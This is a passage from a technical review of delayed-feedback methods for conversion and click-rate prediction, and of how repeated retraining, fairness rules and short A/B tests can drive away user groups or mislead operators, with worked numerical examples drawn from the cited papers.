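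For a very recent click, exp(−λt) is nearly 1, so the sum is nearly 1 whatever p is, and the click has almost no effect on training. For a very old click, the sum is close to 1 − p, the likelihood that a standard classifier assigns to a failure. A click without a purchase therefore gradually comes to count as a failure, at a speed that depends on how quickly people usually buy after clicking that kind of ad.

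Training looks for the parameters of both models that make the whole log most likely, by maximizing

Σ over purchases [log p + log λ − λd] + Σ over other clicks log[1 − p + p exp(−λt)]

The two models have to be trained together because p and λ both appear in the second sum. One method alternates between two steps, which *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) describes for its own version. The first step uses the current models to calculate the chance that each click without a purchase will still lead to one. With the true values from the example, this chance is 3.9% for a day-old click on the fast ad and 8.3% for one on the slow ad. After two weeks, it is practically zero for the fast ad and 0.7% for the slow one. The second step retrains both models, counting the day-old click on the slow ad as 8.3% of a success and 91.7% of a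 failure. After training, the platform discards the delay model and uses only p.

The timing of the recorded purchases shows whether an ad leads to few purchases or its buyers just take longer. The fast ad gets 62% of its first-day purchases in the first 12 hours, while the slow ad gets 52%. The slow ad's more even spread implies that many of its purchases are still to come. But 1,000 clicks on the slow ad produce only about 18 purchases in a day, too few to tell 52% from 62%. The method therefore depends on older clicks and on data from similar ads.

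### Delays that are not exponential

The accuracy of the extrapolation depends on how well the assumed distribution of delays matches the real one. Suppose 5% of the people who click buy within a day or two and another 5% buy three weeks later, on payday. In a log that covers one week, the purchases would fit a fast exponential curve well, and the model would estimate a purchase rate near 5% when the true rate is 10%.

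Real delays often don't follow an exponential curve. Yasui and colleagues found a 24-hour cycle in the Criteo data, with patterns that varied between campaigns. Yoshikawa and Imai keep Chapelle's two likelihoods but let the hazard rise and fall over time. They build it from bell-shaped curves centered at evenly spaced times, and learn each curve's height from ad and user features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction*, considered this method too complex for industrial use. Their model at Alibaba divides the delay into days and predicts the day of purchase, with a final category for all later purchases.

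A flexible curve helps only over the range of delays in the log, so it can't capture the payday purchases if no recorded click is three weeks old. Wang and colleagues also explicitly assume, as Chapelle's model does, that given the features, the time since a click is independent of whether the user will eventually buy. This is reasonable when nothing else changes. During a sale, however, the newest clicks may be more likely to lead to a purchase, and a model without a feature for the sale could wrongly fit the higher purchase rate as faster buying.

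### Twitter's duplicate records

At Twitter, the outcome was a click on a video ad, which could come a minute, an hour or a day after the ad appeared. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, report that delaying model updates by even five minutes could seriously harm performance. Chapelle's method would have required repeated snapshots of the data to record how much time had passed, and these would have taken a lot of storage.

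Their system logs every impression (one showing of an ad to one user) as a negative and trains on it immediately. If the user later clicks, the system adds a second copy of the record with a positive label and keeps the original negative.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 impressions lead to a click. The log will eventually contain 1,000 negatives and 100 positives, so the share of positives, b, is 100/1,100, or 9.1%, while the true click rate, p, is 10%. In general b = p/(1 + p), and solving for p gives

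p = b/(1 − b)

An operator can train an ordinary model on the duplicated log and apply this formula to its predictions. Ktena and colleagues call this fake negative calibration. The correction is tiny for rare outcomes, but if half of all impressions led to a click, the uncorrected model would predict a 33% click rate.

Their other method, fake negative weighting, corrects the training instead. It uses importance weighting, which weights each record by how common it would be in correct data relative to the actual log. Positives get a weight of 1 + p and negatives a weight of (1 − p)(1 + p). In the example, the 100 positives count as 110 and the 1,000 negatives as 990, so positives make up the correct 10% of the total. Since p is the value the model is being trained to predict, the system uses the model's current prediction in its place. Ktena and colleagues show that training still moves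 the prediction towards the true value.

They compared the methods by relative cross entropy. Cross entropy, also called log loss, is the average of −log(probability given to what actually happened), so lower is better. Relative cross entropy is the percentage by which a model improves on always predicting the average click rate:

relative cross entropy = 100 × (cross entropy of the average − cross entropy of the model)/cross entropy of the average

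The offline comparison used 668 million training records from four days and tested the models on the following day. The online test ran for a week, with each method serving 1% of traffic. These are the results for a neural network:

| Training method | Relative cross entropy, offline | Relative cross entropy, online | Online revenue per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss without correction | 7.81 | 7.68 | 100 |
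| Chapelle's model | 12.11 | not tested | not tested |
| Fake negative weighting | 13.54 | 13.39 | 155.1 |
| Fake negative calibration | 13.58 | 13.37 | 154.4 |

The revenue figures are relative to a model trained with log loss. Monetized click rate also rose, by about 23%. Another method, which in effect reverses one negative update whenever a positive label arrives, matched the best two methods offline but diverged after two days online.

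A platform shouldn't expect a lasting 55% increase in revenue from this change, because the test ignored advertisers' budgets when it chose which ads to show. The benefit also depended on the setting. On Criteo's smaller public log of purchases, with a simpler model, log loss, Chapelle's model and calibration all scored about 17.3, while weighting scored 16.3.

Both corrections remove the distortion caused by the extra negatives, but they don't add clicks or purchases that have not happened yet. They assume that the positives in the log are representative. This is true in a steady stream, where late positives from old impressions make up for those still missing from new ones, but a new campaign has no old impressions. If a platform applied this method to purchases and launched the two ads from the earlier example today, the calibrated estimates at the end of the first day would be 3.7% and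 0.9%. Ktena and colleagues acknowledge that the false negatives reach the model before the positives, and suggest time-dependent weights as future work. *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) adds that duplicate records often interfere with the model's training.

### Weighting for feedback shift

Yasui and colleagues give the name feedback shift to the difference between the labels available in training and the final ones. They correct it with importance weights that take the delay into account:

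- A click with a recorded purchase gets a weight of 1/(the chance that an eventual buyer would have bought by now).
- A click without one gets a weight of 1 − (the chance that a purchase is still to come).

After one day, 1,000 clicks on the slow ad have produced about 18 purchases. Each purchase gets a weight of 5.5, for a total of 100. Each of the other 982 clicks gets a weight of 0.917, for a total of 900, so the weighted purchase rate is 10%. The weight on purchases works like the censoring weights in survival analysis. The weight on the other clicks keeps unresolved clicks in the data, whereas censoring weights would drop them.

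To estimate the weights, Yasui and colleagues set a cutoff date in the past, for example a week ago. They discard later clicks and check which of the remaining ones had no purchase by the cutoff but have one now. A classifier learns from these cases how likely a label is to change. This method doesn't require a formula for the shape of the delay, but it assumes that last week's delays resemble this week's, and that nearly everyone who clicked before the cutoff and will eventually buy has already done so.

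On the Criteo data, log loss was 0.4076 without a correction, 0.3989 with Chapelle's model and 0.3928 with the weights. Training with the weights took about 2 hours, compared with 140 for Chapelle's model. In data from three of the company's own campaigns, the weights gave a statistically significant improvement only in the one that counted purchases for a full week.

In a 14-day A/B test on that campaign, the weighted model produced 31% more purchases and raised advertising costs by 28%. The cost per purchase fell by 2%, which was not statistically significant. The old model had underestimated purchase rates and bid too little. The correction mostly led to more advertising at about the same cost per purchase, which suited an advertiser who wanted a larger campaign.

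### Late purchases from a changing audience

Purchases recorded today come from clicks made on many different days, so their delays depend on past traffic as well as buyers' habits. A campaign launched three days ago, for example, can't yet have produced a purchase five days after a click. A platform that relied only on its recorded delays would therefore underestimate how long its customers take to buy.

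Li and colleagues correct for this in the advertising system of the short-video app Kwai. When a purchase arrives, their method groups earlier clicks of the same kind by age and adds up the purchases the platform had expected from each group. A long delay counts as stronger evidence of slow buying if few clicks were old enough to produce it. Late purchases train only the delay model. The purchase model trains on recent clicks, which are labeled after a short wait, and uses the delay model to account for people who will buy later.

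Li and colleagues measured how much each method closed the gap in log loss between a model trained on labels taken one hour after the click and an unusable "oracle" trained on the final 30-day labels. On the Criteo data, Chapelle's model closed 24% of the gap, feedback-shift weighting 43% and their new method 90%. On Kwai's data, the figures were 5%, 29% and 90%. They were testing their own method, but they also ran an A/B test against Kwai's existing system, which already used a form of feedback-shift weighting. Purchases and other paid-for actions rose by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%. The ratio of predicted to actual outcomes rose from 0.961 to 0.990, so the older correction had left predictions about 4% too low.

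The test ran for eight days, but Li and colleagues waited until every user's 30-day window had closed before calculating the results. An earlier count would have favoured whichever system found the faster buyers. Their method assumes that the platform's past predictions are right on average within each group of similar clicks, and that buyers within a group share a stable pattern of delays.

### Choosing how long to count purchases

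An advertiser can also choose to count only purchases made within a certain window. The stated goal then includes a preference for fast buyers, and a purchase on day eight doesn't count if the window is seven days.

A separate model for each possible window would be expensive. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpolation*, start from Meta's existing predictions for one day and seven days and estimate the windows in between:

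rate within the window = (1 − α) × one-day rate + α × seven-day rate

The number α rises from 0 to 1 as the window lengthens. In Meta's data, 15.7% of cases had led to the desired action within one day and 18.0% within seven. The method was nearly as accurate as a dedicated model for each window, and slightly more accurate for windows of five and six days, because the dedicated models' labels took longer to arrive.

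The predictions are personalized, but α is the same for everyone. In the two-ad example, the correct α for a three-day window is 0.87 for the fast ad and 0.47 for the slow one. Any single value between them would overrate one ad and underrate the other.

### Whether an ad causes a purchase or only hastens it

A high purchase rate doesn't show that an ad caused the purchases. Uplift modelling estimates the difference that a treatment, such as a discount or a notification, makes to each user. Delay can bias this estimate even in a randomized experiment. Suppose 10% of users will buy with or without a discount, but the discount cuts the average delay from five days to one. After one day, 6.3% of users with the discount and 1.8% of users without it have bought, an apparent effect of 4.5 percentage points, even though the discount has no effect on how many users eventually buy.

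*Uplift Modeling with Delayed Feedback* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which treatment effects are identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine them despite the delay. The method learns each user's response time and eventual outcome together, with and without the treatment. One application is choosing how often to send push notifications, which can make users more active but can also lead them to switch notifications off. Either response can come after the observation window closes. The method was evaluated partly through a 14-day A/B test with more than a billion users.

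### Fresh and delayed signals in live-streaming

On live-streaming services, some outcome signals arrive within minutes and others take weeks. A viewer may watch a channel several times before following it, and pay for a subscription even later. In *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming*, Gu, Tavares and colleagues at Twitch train one model to predict short viewing, for which labels are available immediately. Other predictions cover chatting, following and spending within 14 days of a recommendation. The ranking score is a weighted sum of all the predictions.

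When Gu and colleagues extended the window to 14 days, they got 12 times as many positive examples of chatting. But for frequent viewers, longer windows made the system better at ranking channels by likely spending and worse at ranking them by likely long viewing. They attribute the decline to crediting recommendations for actions that were no longer related to them.

In an A/B test, the combined system raised the number of daily viewers by 0.09% and revenue per frequent viewer by 0.56%. Revenue per new or occasional viewer fell by 0.72%, but that change was not statistically significant. Gu and colleagues then weighted viewer behaviors differently for the two groups, so the system ranks channels mainly by short viewing for new or occasional viewers and gives more weight to chatting, following and spending for frequent ones.

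Another approach fills in the unfinished outcomes with estimates. *Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts how long a user will watch a streamer over the next three days. For recent cases, a second model estimates the remaining viewing time from the viewing time so far. Each day the system copies its main model, trains the copy on these estimates, uses it for one day and throws it away. The main model learns only from completed three-day records, so errors in the estimates can't build up in it.

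### Purchases that never reach the log

A recorded purchase may not be final either. Luo and colleagues studied Taobao purchases that were later refunded. A model trained directly to predict unrefunded purchases overestimated them by 24%, compared with 4% for a model that predicted purchases and refunds separately. A system that learns from the purchase before the refund arrives will favour products that people buy and send back.

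All these methods also assume that every purchase eventually appears in the log. But a user may click an ad on a phone and buy the product on a laptop, or in a shop, without the platform linking the two. If only a share r of purchases is ever recorded, Chapelle's model estimates p × r, even with a perfect delay model and unlimited data. In the example, if half of the slow ad's buyers finish on another device, its estimated purchase rate settles at 5%. Feedback-shift weights have the same limit, because Yasui and colleagues learn them from purchases that were recorded late, not from those that were never recorded. The platform would then favour ads whose buyers are easy to track. It can't work out r from the click log, but it could measure r by matching a sample of clicks to the advertisers' own sales records.

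## User groups that shrink because the model serves them badly

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses speech recognition as its motivating example. Recognizers with high overall accuracy make many more errors on minority accents. Speakers with those accents become discouraged and leave, so the next version trains on less of their speech and may serve the remaining speakers even worse. The paper calls this disparity amplification. The departures are also a case of informative censoring, because people leave in response to the errors. A platform can recover a late purchase by waiting or by checking an advertiser's sales records, but neither method recovers the speech of people who have given up on a voice assistant.

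### Refitting the model to whoever is present

In their model, each group of users changes in size from one round to the next:

next size = present size × ν(loss) + new arrivals

The loss is the group's average error under the current model. The retention function ν (nu) gives the share of the group's users who stay, and this share falls as the loss rises. After each round, the operator refits the model to minimize the average loss across all current users, so a group influences the model in proportion to its size.

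If the model's loss on a group stays constant, the group's size settles at arrivals/(1 − retention). With 1,000 newcomers a round, a group that keeps 90% of its users each round levels off at 10,000 people, and one that keeps half levels off at 2,000.

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that each start with 1,000 users and gain 1,000 more each round. The share of a group that leaves equals the model's error rate for that group. The model has to separate two classes of points with a straight line. One line works well for both groups, but the best line for either group alone is right only half the time for the other.

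At first the model finds the shared line, and both groups get similar, high accuracy. Then chance errors leave slightly fewer users in one group, and the refitted line tilts towards the other group. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data comes from the shrinking group. In most repeated runs, that group's accuracy begins to fall rapidly after about 300 rounds.

The losing group still gains newcomers every round, so it never empties. It becomes a tiny share of the data because the model makes almost no errors on the favoured group, so that group keeps nearly everyone who joins.

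A group doesn't have this steady supply of newcomers if people tend to join services used by others like them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) simulates a platform with 495 users from one group and 505 from another. Each round, users in the first group have a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation and users in the second have a 50% chance. Everyone without a recommendation leaves, and replacements come from the two groups in proportion to their current sizes. On average, the first group's share falls by about 2.5 percentage points in the first round and keeps falling. The group can disappear even though the model never retrains, because its users leave at a higher rate and fewer newcomers join from it as its share shrinks.

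### Why an equal start does not last

A simpler example from Hashimoto and colleagues shows when retraining amplifies a small imbalance. One group of users sits at −1 on a number line and the other at +1. The model fits a single number θ, each user's loss is the squared distance from θ, and the retention function is exp(−loss). With equal groups, the best fit is θ = 0. Everyone then has a loss of 1, and 37% of each group stays.

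If one group grows to 55% of users, the best θ moves 0.1 towards it, which lowers that group's loss to 0.81 and raises the other group's to 1.21. About 44% of the larger group then stays, compared with 30% of the smaller one.

The equal solution is unstable if the following inequality holds:

effect of refitting > (1 − retention)/(sensitivity of retention to loss/number of groups)

The left side measures how much refitting separates the groups' losses when the mix of users shifts. As θ moves away from 0, one group's loss rises at a rate of 2 and the other's falls at the same rate. The curvature of the average loss, which measures how strongly the data constrain θ, is 2. The left side is therefore (2² + 2²)/2 = 4.

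The right side is the largest effect that the flow of users can offset. Its numerator is the share of users who leave each round. A high departure rate is stabilizing because equal numbers of newcomers replace the people who left. The denominator measures how sharply retention reacts to a change in loss. The right side is therefore 0.63/(0.37/2), or about 3.4. The left side, 4, is larger, so any small imbalance grows.

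Because 37% of users stay each round, 37% of an existing imbalance would carry over even if both groups had the same loss. The difference in losses adds another 74%, so a small imbalance grows by about 10% a round and doubles roughly every seven rounds.

The process continues until θ fits one group almost perfectly. That group's loss is then nearly 0, while the other group's is nearly 4 and only 2% of its members stay each round. The average loss of current users falls from 1 towards 0. Departures improve the average, as they did with the subscribers' rising ratings, but here the people who remain in the smaller group also get worse service than before.

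The equal solution would be stable if retention were exp(−2 × loss). Only 14% of users would then stay at that solution, the right side would rise to 6.4, and small imbalances would die out because most people present would be newcomers. If the loss is instead the plain distance from θ, the best θ jumps to whichever group is larger, even by one person. Hashimoto and colleagues show that no retention function can keep the equal solution stable in that case.

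### Robust optimization as a remedy

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to do well on the worst mix of users within a set range, while ordinary training uses only the current mix. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users. Giving its members ten times their normal weight and everyone else none produces a mix that contains only that group. If the range includes this mix, the robust loss (the loss on the worst mix) can't be lower than the group's own loss. Lowering the robust loss therefore also limits the loss of that group and of every other group at least as large.

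Hashimoto and colleagues measure the range by the average squared difference between people's new weights and 1, known as the chi-squared divergence. They prove that a range of (1/α − 1)² covers every group that makes up at least a share α of the population. The required range is 16 to cover groups as small as 20% and 81 to cover groups as small as 10%. The operator doesn't need to know who belongs to which group or how many groups there are, but does need a lower limit on the size of the smallest one.

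The operator picks a loss threshold, ignores users below it, and minimizes the average squared amount by which the other users' losses exceed it. With a threshold of 1, users with losses of 0.5, 1.2 and 2 contribute 0, 0.04 and 1 to the total, so training concentrates on the third user.

Improving results for small groups can greatly increase the loss for everyone else. If 90% of users are at −1 and 10% at +1, ordinary training chooses θ = −0.8, which gives losses of 0.04 and 3.24 and an average of 0.36. DRO designed for groups of 10% chooses θ = 0, where everyone's loss is 1. An operator who wants as many users as possible might prefer the unequal result here, since a group with no loss never leaves. Hashimoto and colleagues cite the philosopher John Rawls to defend protecting the worst-off group, and acknowledge the standard objection that this is extremely averse to risk.

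They also prove that if the robust loss stays below a limit set by the retention function and the arrivals, no group's share of users will fall below the chosen minimum over time, though they concede that this condition is hard to check in practice. In the 500-round simulation, DRO designed for groups of at least 20% kept accuracy at about 80%. When a group made up only 1% of the data, the model still classified 75% of its cases correctly.

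DRO can only give more weight to people who are still in the data, and no training method can protect a group that has almost disappeared from it. DRO can also give more weight to noise instead of a minority group, because corrupted or malicious records have high losses too. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the people with high losses may not match any group known to suffer discrimination.

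### The autocomplete experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested DRO on people, using text prediction. They trained simple next-word models on 366,361 tweets in either African-American English or Standard-American English. They set the share of African-American English at 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90%, and at each share they trained one model the ordinary way and one with DRO, making ten models in total.

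Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects, using an on-screen keyboard that showed suggestions from one of the models. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. Fifty workers tried each combination of model and dialect, for 1,000 responses.

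The researchers used the yes-or-no answers as retention rates, filled in the values between the tested shares, and simulated repeated rounds. Compared with ordinary training, DRO raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%, but slightly lowered both for Standard-American English. Workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, a preference the training loss didn't capture.

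The ratings are evidence that DRO can improve a product for people writing in a minority dialect, but they are weaker evidence about departures, because nobody had the chance to leave. The study assigned workers a dialect regardless of how they themselves write, and it measured retention by their stated intention after one short task. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the later rounds because a fully live experiment would have been too expensive.

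### Fairness rules that drive a group away

An operator who knows which group each person belongs to could instead require the model to treat the groups equally in some respect. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) shows that this can fail if the requirement equalizes something other than what makes people leave.

In their main example, a system accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold, and users leave when it makes too many errors about their group. They compare four rules:

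- the same threshold for both groups
- equal acceptance rates (statistical parity)
- equal acceptance rates among unqualified people (their version of equal opportunity)
- equal average loss

Under any of the first three rules, raising one group's threshold means raising the other's too. The operator minimizes total error, so both thresholds move towards the values that suit the larger group. That group's error falls, more of its members stay, and its influence on the thresholds grows. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a group whose share begins to fall will keep losing share until the system settles. If arrivals are equal but one group ends up losing 10% of its members a round and the other 30%, the first will eventually be three times as large as the second.

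Equal loss prevents this, because groups with the same loss leave at the same rate. But it can require worse decisions for the group that is easier to predict, and it would be the wrong rule if people left for a different reason, such as being turned down for a loan. Zhang and colleagues provide a method for deriving a suitable rule from a model of why people leave, but operators rarely have a complete model. Their experiments simulated departures using artificial data and a public income dataset.

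*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a broader class of models that change the data they are trained on. Even when repeated retraining converges, the result can be very unequal across groups, and common fairness methods may fail to correct this or may prevent convergence.

### When users can switch to another service

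People who leave a service often join a competitor, which then learns from them. In the number-line example, two services could sit at −1 and +1 and give everyone a loss of zero. With a single service, the lowest possible average loss is 1 when the groups are equal in size.

Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) study this process in general in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*. Groups of users move towards services that make fewer errors for them, and each service adjusts its model to the users it has. They prove that the total error never rises, because both kinds of change lower it. This total includes people who have switched services, so the improvement doesn't come from losing track of dissatisfied users. They also prove that in a stable outcome each group uses only one service, except in special cases where several services are equally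 good and ideal for it.

The stable outcome may still be poor. In one example, two groups each make up 45% of the population and sit at 0 and 1, and a third makes up 10% and sits at 5. With two services and squared loss, the best arrangement puts one service at 0.5 for the two large groups and the other at 5, for a total loss of about 0.23. But the services can also get stuck at 0 and 1.73, where the small group shares the second service with the group at 1. Nobody gains by switching, and neither service can improve for its current users, yet the total loss is 1.31 and the small group's loss is 10.7.

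Adding services usually lowers total error but can raise it for some groups, as happened in simulations by Dean and colleagues. They also simulated three services that predict commuting times for six racial groups, using real Californian census data but simulated switching between services. The groups again sorted themselves between the services.

When more services compete, each also gets less data. *Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and Kwon, 2020) reports simulations on several public datasets in which users tended to choose the predictor that was right about them. Competing predictors became better for some kinds of user and worse on the population as a whole. With one type of model and a dataset of hand postures, users got the most accurate predictions from 16 competitors. Predictions were less accurate with fewer competitors because users had too little choice, and with more because each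 competitor had too few examples to learn from.

### The overspecialization trap

A market can therefore serve its users well even though each service would perform badly for most people. Whether this is a failure depends on which error matters. Dean and colleagues count the errors that people experience at the services they use. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) ask how each service would perform on the whole population, which matters if its operator wants to attract new users.

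In Narang and colleagues' model, users go to a favourite service with probability τ (tau) and otherwise choose whichever predicts best for them. A service that predicts poorly for outsiders gets little data from them, so it can't learn to serve them. Narang and colleagues call this the overspecialization trap. They prove that when τ is at least one half, there are markets in which some service's error on the whole population becomes arbitrarily large, even though a single model with a low error for everyone exists. For example, a service whose customers are all in their twenties might fit a trend with age that is accurate for them but badly wrong for pensioners, and it couldn't detect the problem from its error on its own users.

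The theorem proves that such markets can exist but doesn't show that they are common. In simulations with film ratings, census records and product reviews, ordinary training also left large gaps when τ was 0.3, a value the proof doesn't cover.

The proposed remedy is to probe rival models before training. The service samples inputs from the whole population, collects the rivals' predictions, and uses the median prediction for each input as a substitute label. It then trains on a mixture of these labels and real outcomes from its own users. The substitute labels are useful if most rivals are good, or if the service knows of a good market leader or a reliable subset of rivals. If no rival is good for everyone, the service can still label each person's input with the prediction from that person's favourite service, because each rival is accurate for its own users.

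Narang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting error. The limit depends mainly on how accurate the rivals' answers are, how much weight they are given and how large the sample is. In the census simulation, where the task was to predict employment, probing raised one service's accuracy from about 60% to 78%, within about one percentage point of the accuracy of a model trained on everyone. Around 50 probed examples were enough for most of the gain. On film ratings, probing reduced squared error from about 6.2 to 3.5.

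Unlike DRO, probing provides information about people who have left or never joined. But it requires access to rivals' predictions and copies the mistakes in them. The proofs cover simple models that learn from a fixed set of these predictions. The process might become unstable if services kept querying one another as they all retrained.

### Departures from a real music service

*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence from a deployed system, based on about 410 million interactions on a large commercial music platform. Listeners counted as popular-heavy if at least 70% of their interactions were with popular items, niche-heavy if at least 70% were with niche items, and departed after 30 days without activity. Close to half of the niche-heavy listeners left, compared with a quarter of the popular-heavy ones.

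This difference in departures was observed in real use and fits the theory, but it doesn't establish that poor recommendations caused the departures, or that losing niche listeners made later versions of the model worse for those who stayed. Niche listeners might also leave because the catalogue lacks what they want, and some of the silent accounts may have come back later.

To study the retraining loop, Shashidhar and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the logs and simulated 100,000 steps. Niche listeners gradually stopped using the service in the simulation. They prove that when the recommender has trouble telling the two groups apart, the niche group starts to withdraw once the other group's share of the population passes a threshold. If the groups are different enough, the recommender can serve and keep both. Making the error rates equal also reduced the problem in their experiments,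 which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' result for departures driven by error.

The threshold can move as people respond to the service. In one simulation with two groups of equal size, the threshold began at 53%, and both groups used the service more. It then fell to 49%, below the first group's 50% share, and the second group began to leave. An operator who had checked only the early rounds would have seen both groups growing.

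## Product experiments that count only the users who remain

An A/B test is usually an early check too. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where experts from 15 online platforms said a typical test lasts between three days and three months. Companies use A/B tests to evaluate changes to recommenders, notifications and chatbots. OpenAI, for example, ran one on the April 2025 ChatGPT update.

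Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for people who use the product while the test runs. Anyone an earlier version drove away is missing from both groups, and so is everyone who will join later. The test can't show whether a change would have kept the users who have already left, and it shows the effect on future users only if they resemble current ones. Sigerson and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

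### A model with arrivals and departures

A change can win an A/B test and still shrink the service in the long run, as Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, proves for a simple model. Shichao Ma, of the review site Yelp, imagines a recommender that gains one unit of new users each period, for example a million people a month. At the end of every period, each user leaves for good with probability

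(1 − q)(1 − e)

Here q is the quality of the recommendations the user gets, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number e is the user's own tendency to stay, which depends on things the company can't observe, such as personality or work.

The company can observe one feature of each user, which places the user in a high segment or a low segment. The old algorithm achieves a quality of 3/4 for the high segment and 1/4 for the low one. Within each segment, e is either 3/4 or 1/4, so there are four types of user. A parameter α sets how closely the segment and e are linked. In Ma's example α is 1/4, so the segment and e are unrelated and each type makes up a quarter of new users.

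At the steady state, arrivals equal departures, so the number of users of each type is again its arrivals divided by its chance of leaving. Suppose a new algorithm raises quality for the low segment from 1/4 to 7/16 and lowers it for the high segment from 3/4 to 45/64. The table compares the two steady states.

| Type of user | Leave each period, old | Leave each period, new | Users, old | Users, new |
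|---|---|---|---|---|
| High segment, e = 3/4 | 6.3% | 7.4% | 4.00 | 3.37 |
| High segment, e = 1/4 | 18.8% | 22.3% | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Low segment, e = 3/4 | 18.8% | 14.1% | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| Low segment, e = 1/4 | 56.3% | 42.2% | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| All | 14.1% | 14.6% | 7.11 | 6.86 |

The company tests the new algorithm on a random sample of its users for one period. The sample still has the mix of users that the old algorithm produced, with three-quarters in the high segment. Average quality in the test is therefore 3/4 × 45/64 + 1/4 × 7/16 = 0.637, compared with 0.625 under the old algorithm. The share of users who leave falls from 14.1% to 13.6%. Both measures improve, so the company launches the new algorithm.

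The user population then rises from 7.11 to about 7.15 over two periods. It drops below its old level in the seventh period and settles at 6.86. Average quality declines from the start and settles at 0.611.

### Why the test gives the wrong answer

Quality and population don't conflict in the long run. Ma proves that between any two steady states they rise or fall together. For each type, arrivals equal users × (1 − q)(1 − e). Dividing both sides by (1 − e) and adding up the four types gives

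users × (1 − average quality) = sum over types of arrivals/(1 − e)

The right side depends only on who arrives, so it is the same for every algorithm. In the example it is 2.67, which equals both 7.11 × 0.375 and 6.86 × 0.389. A lower average quality therefore always comes with a smaller population. The equation does not hold during the test because arrivals and departures are out of balance.

In that one period, all departures count equally. If the company gave the new algorithm to everyone, it would prevent 0.125 units of departures in the low segment and cause 0.094 in the high segment, which looks like a gain. But under the old algorithm, a new user stays for 10.7 periods on average in the high segment and only 3.6 in the low segment. The service therefore loses more user time from each extra departure in the high segment than it gains from each one prevented in the low segment. In the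 long run, the low segment gains 0.59 units of users and the high segment loses 0.84, so switching is the wrong decision, and a larger test would only make the company more confident in it.

Ma leaves open whether experimenters should analyze segments separately. Doing so would solve the problem in this example. The departure rate in the test rises from 9.4% to 11.1% in the high segment and falls from 28.1% to 21.1% in the low one. Each segment gains 0.5 units of new users every period. Dividing 0.5 by each segment's new departure rate (before rounding) predicts 4.49 units of users in the high segment and 2.37 in the low one. The total, 6.86, matches the new steady state exactly because the new algorithm immediately multiplies the chance of leaving by the same factor for everyone within a segment. Real users may take months to react, and a company may not know which segments matter.

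Ma's results are mathematical proofs and a simulation, with no data from a real service. For both test results to improve while the service shrinks, the percentage gain in quality for the low segment must be more than nine times the percentage loss for the high segment. In the example, the gain is 75% and the loss is 6.25%. Participants in the industry workshop thought that effects rarely change sign after a test, though they named some exceptions.

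The model applies to mature services that people are free to join and leave. A service that changes its algorithm every few weeks might never reach a steady state. Ma therefore suggests looking for real evidence at companies where layoffs or mergers disrupted the team behind a recommender. A recommender that received only minimal maintenance would change little, so its user population could reach the steady state.

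### Users who have not appeared yet

Ma's test takes a fair sample of current users, but a real test has to wait for people to visit, and the most frequent visitors arrive first. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a website of 200 users. Half visit every day, and each of the others has a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test includes all 100 heavy users and about 50 light ones, so heavy users make up about two-thirds of the sample but half of the population.

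In this example the imbalance disappears quickly, since about 99 of the 100 light users will have visited within a week. It lasts longer on sites where some people visit only once a month or once a year. If users' daily chances of visiting are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share who have not visited after k days is 1/(k + 1), which is one in eight after a week and one in 15 after two weeks.

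The missing users matter for a metric such as average clicks per user per day, in which days without a visit count as zero. The test averages only over people who have visited at least once, which makes the effect look too large. For tests that are not too short,

heavy-user bias ≈ true effect × f(0)/k

where f(0) measures how common users with almost no activity are. Doubling the length of the test only halves the bias.

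An analyst can also use the formula to reduce the bias, by multiplying the estimate from k days by k and subtracting (k − 1) times the estimate from k − 1 days. This cancels the part of the bias that shrinks as 1/k. To reduce noise, the published method leaves out each day in turn and averages the results. In simulated 14-day tests with a true effect of 0.333, it reduced the bias from 0.022 to about −0.002, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the simulated change also had a novelty effect that wore off, the bias fell from 0.037 to 0.013.

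The derivation assumes that the population is fixed and that the change doesn't affect how often people visit. The correction can therefore account for light users who have not appeared yet, but not for users who leave because of the change.

Wang, Han and Huang (2025) show the problem in *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling*, using a live nine-day test with 333,870 users on the Chinese platform WeChat. The new algorithm ranked search results higher if the user had looked at that content in the previous week. It seemed to raise the click rate for the first four days, but had no significant effect from the fifth day. The earliest participants were mostly heavy users, whose richer histories gave the algorithm more information for ranking results.

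The correction uses survival analysis, with a user's first visit as the event. A Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the chance that each kind of user has joined the test by a given day, and users who were unlikely to have joined by then get more weight. On WeChat, the weighted estimate showed the lack of an effect two days before the unweighted one did.

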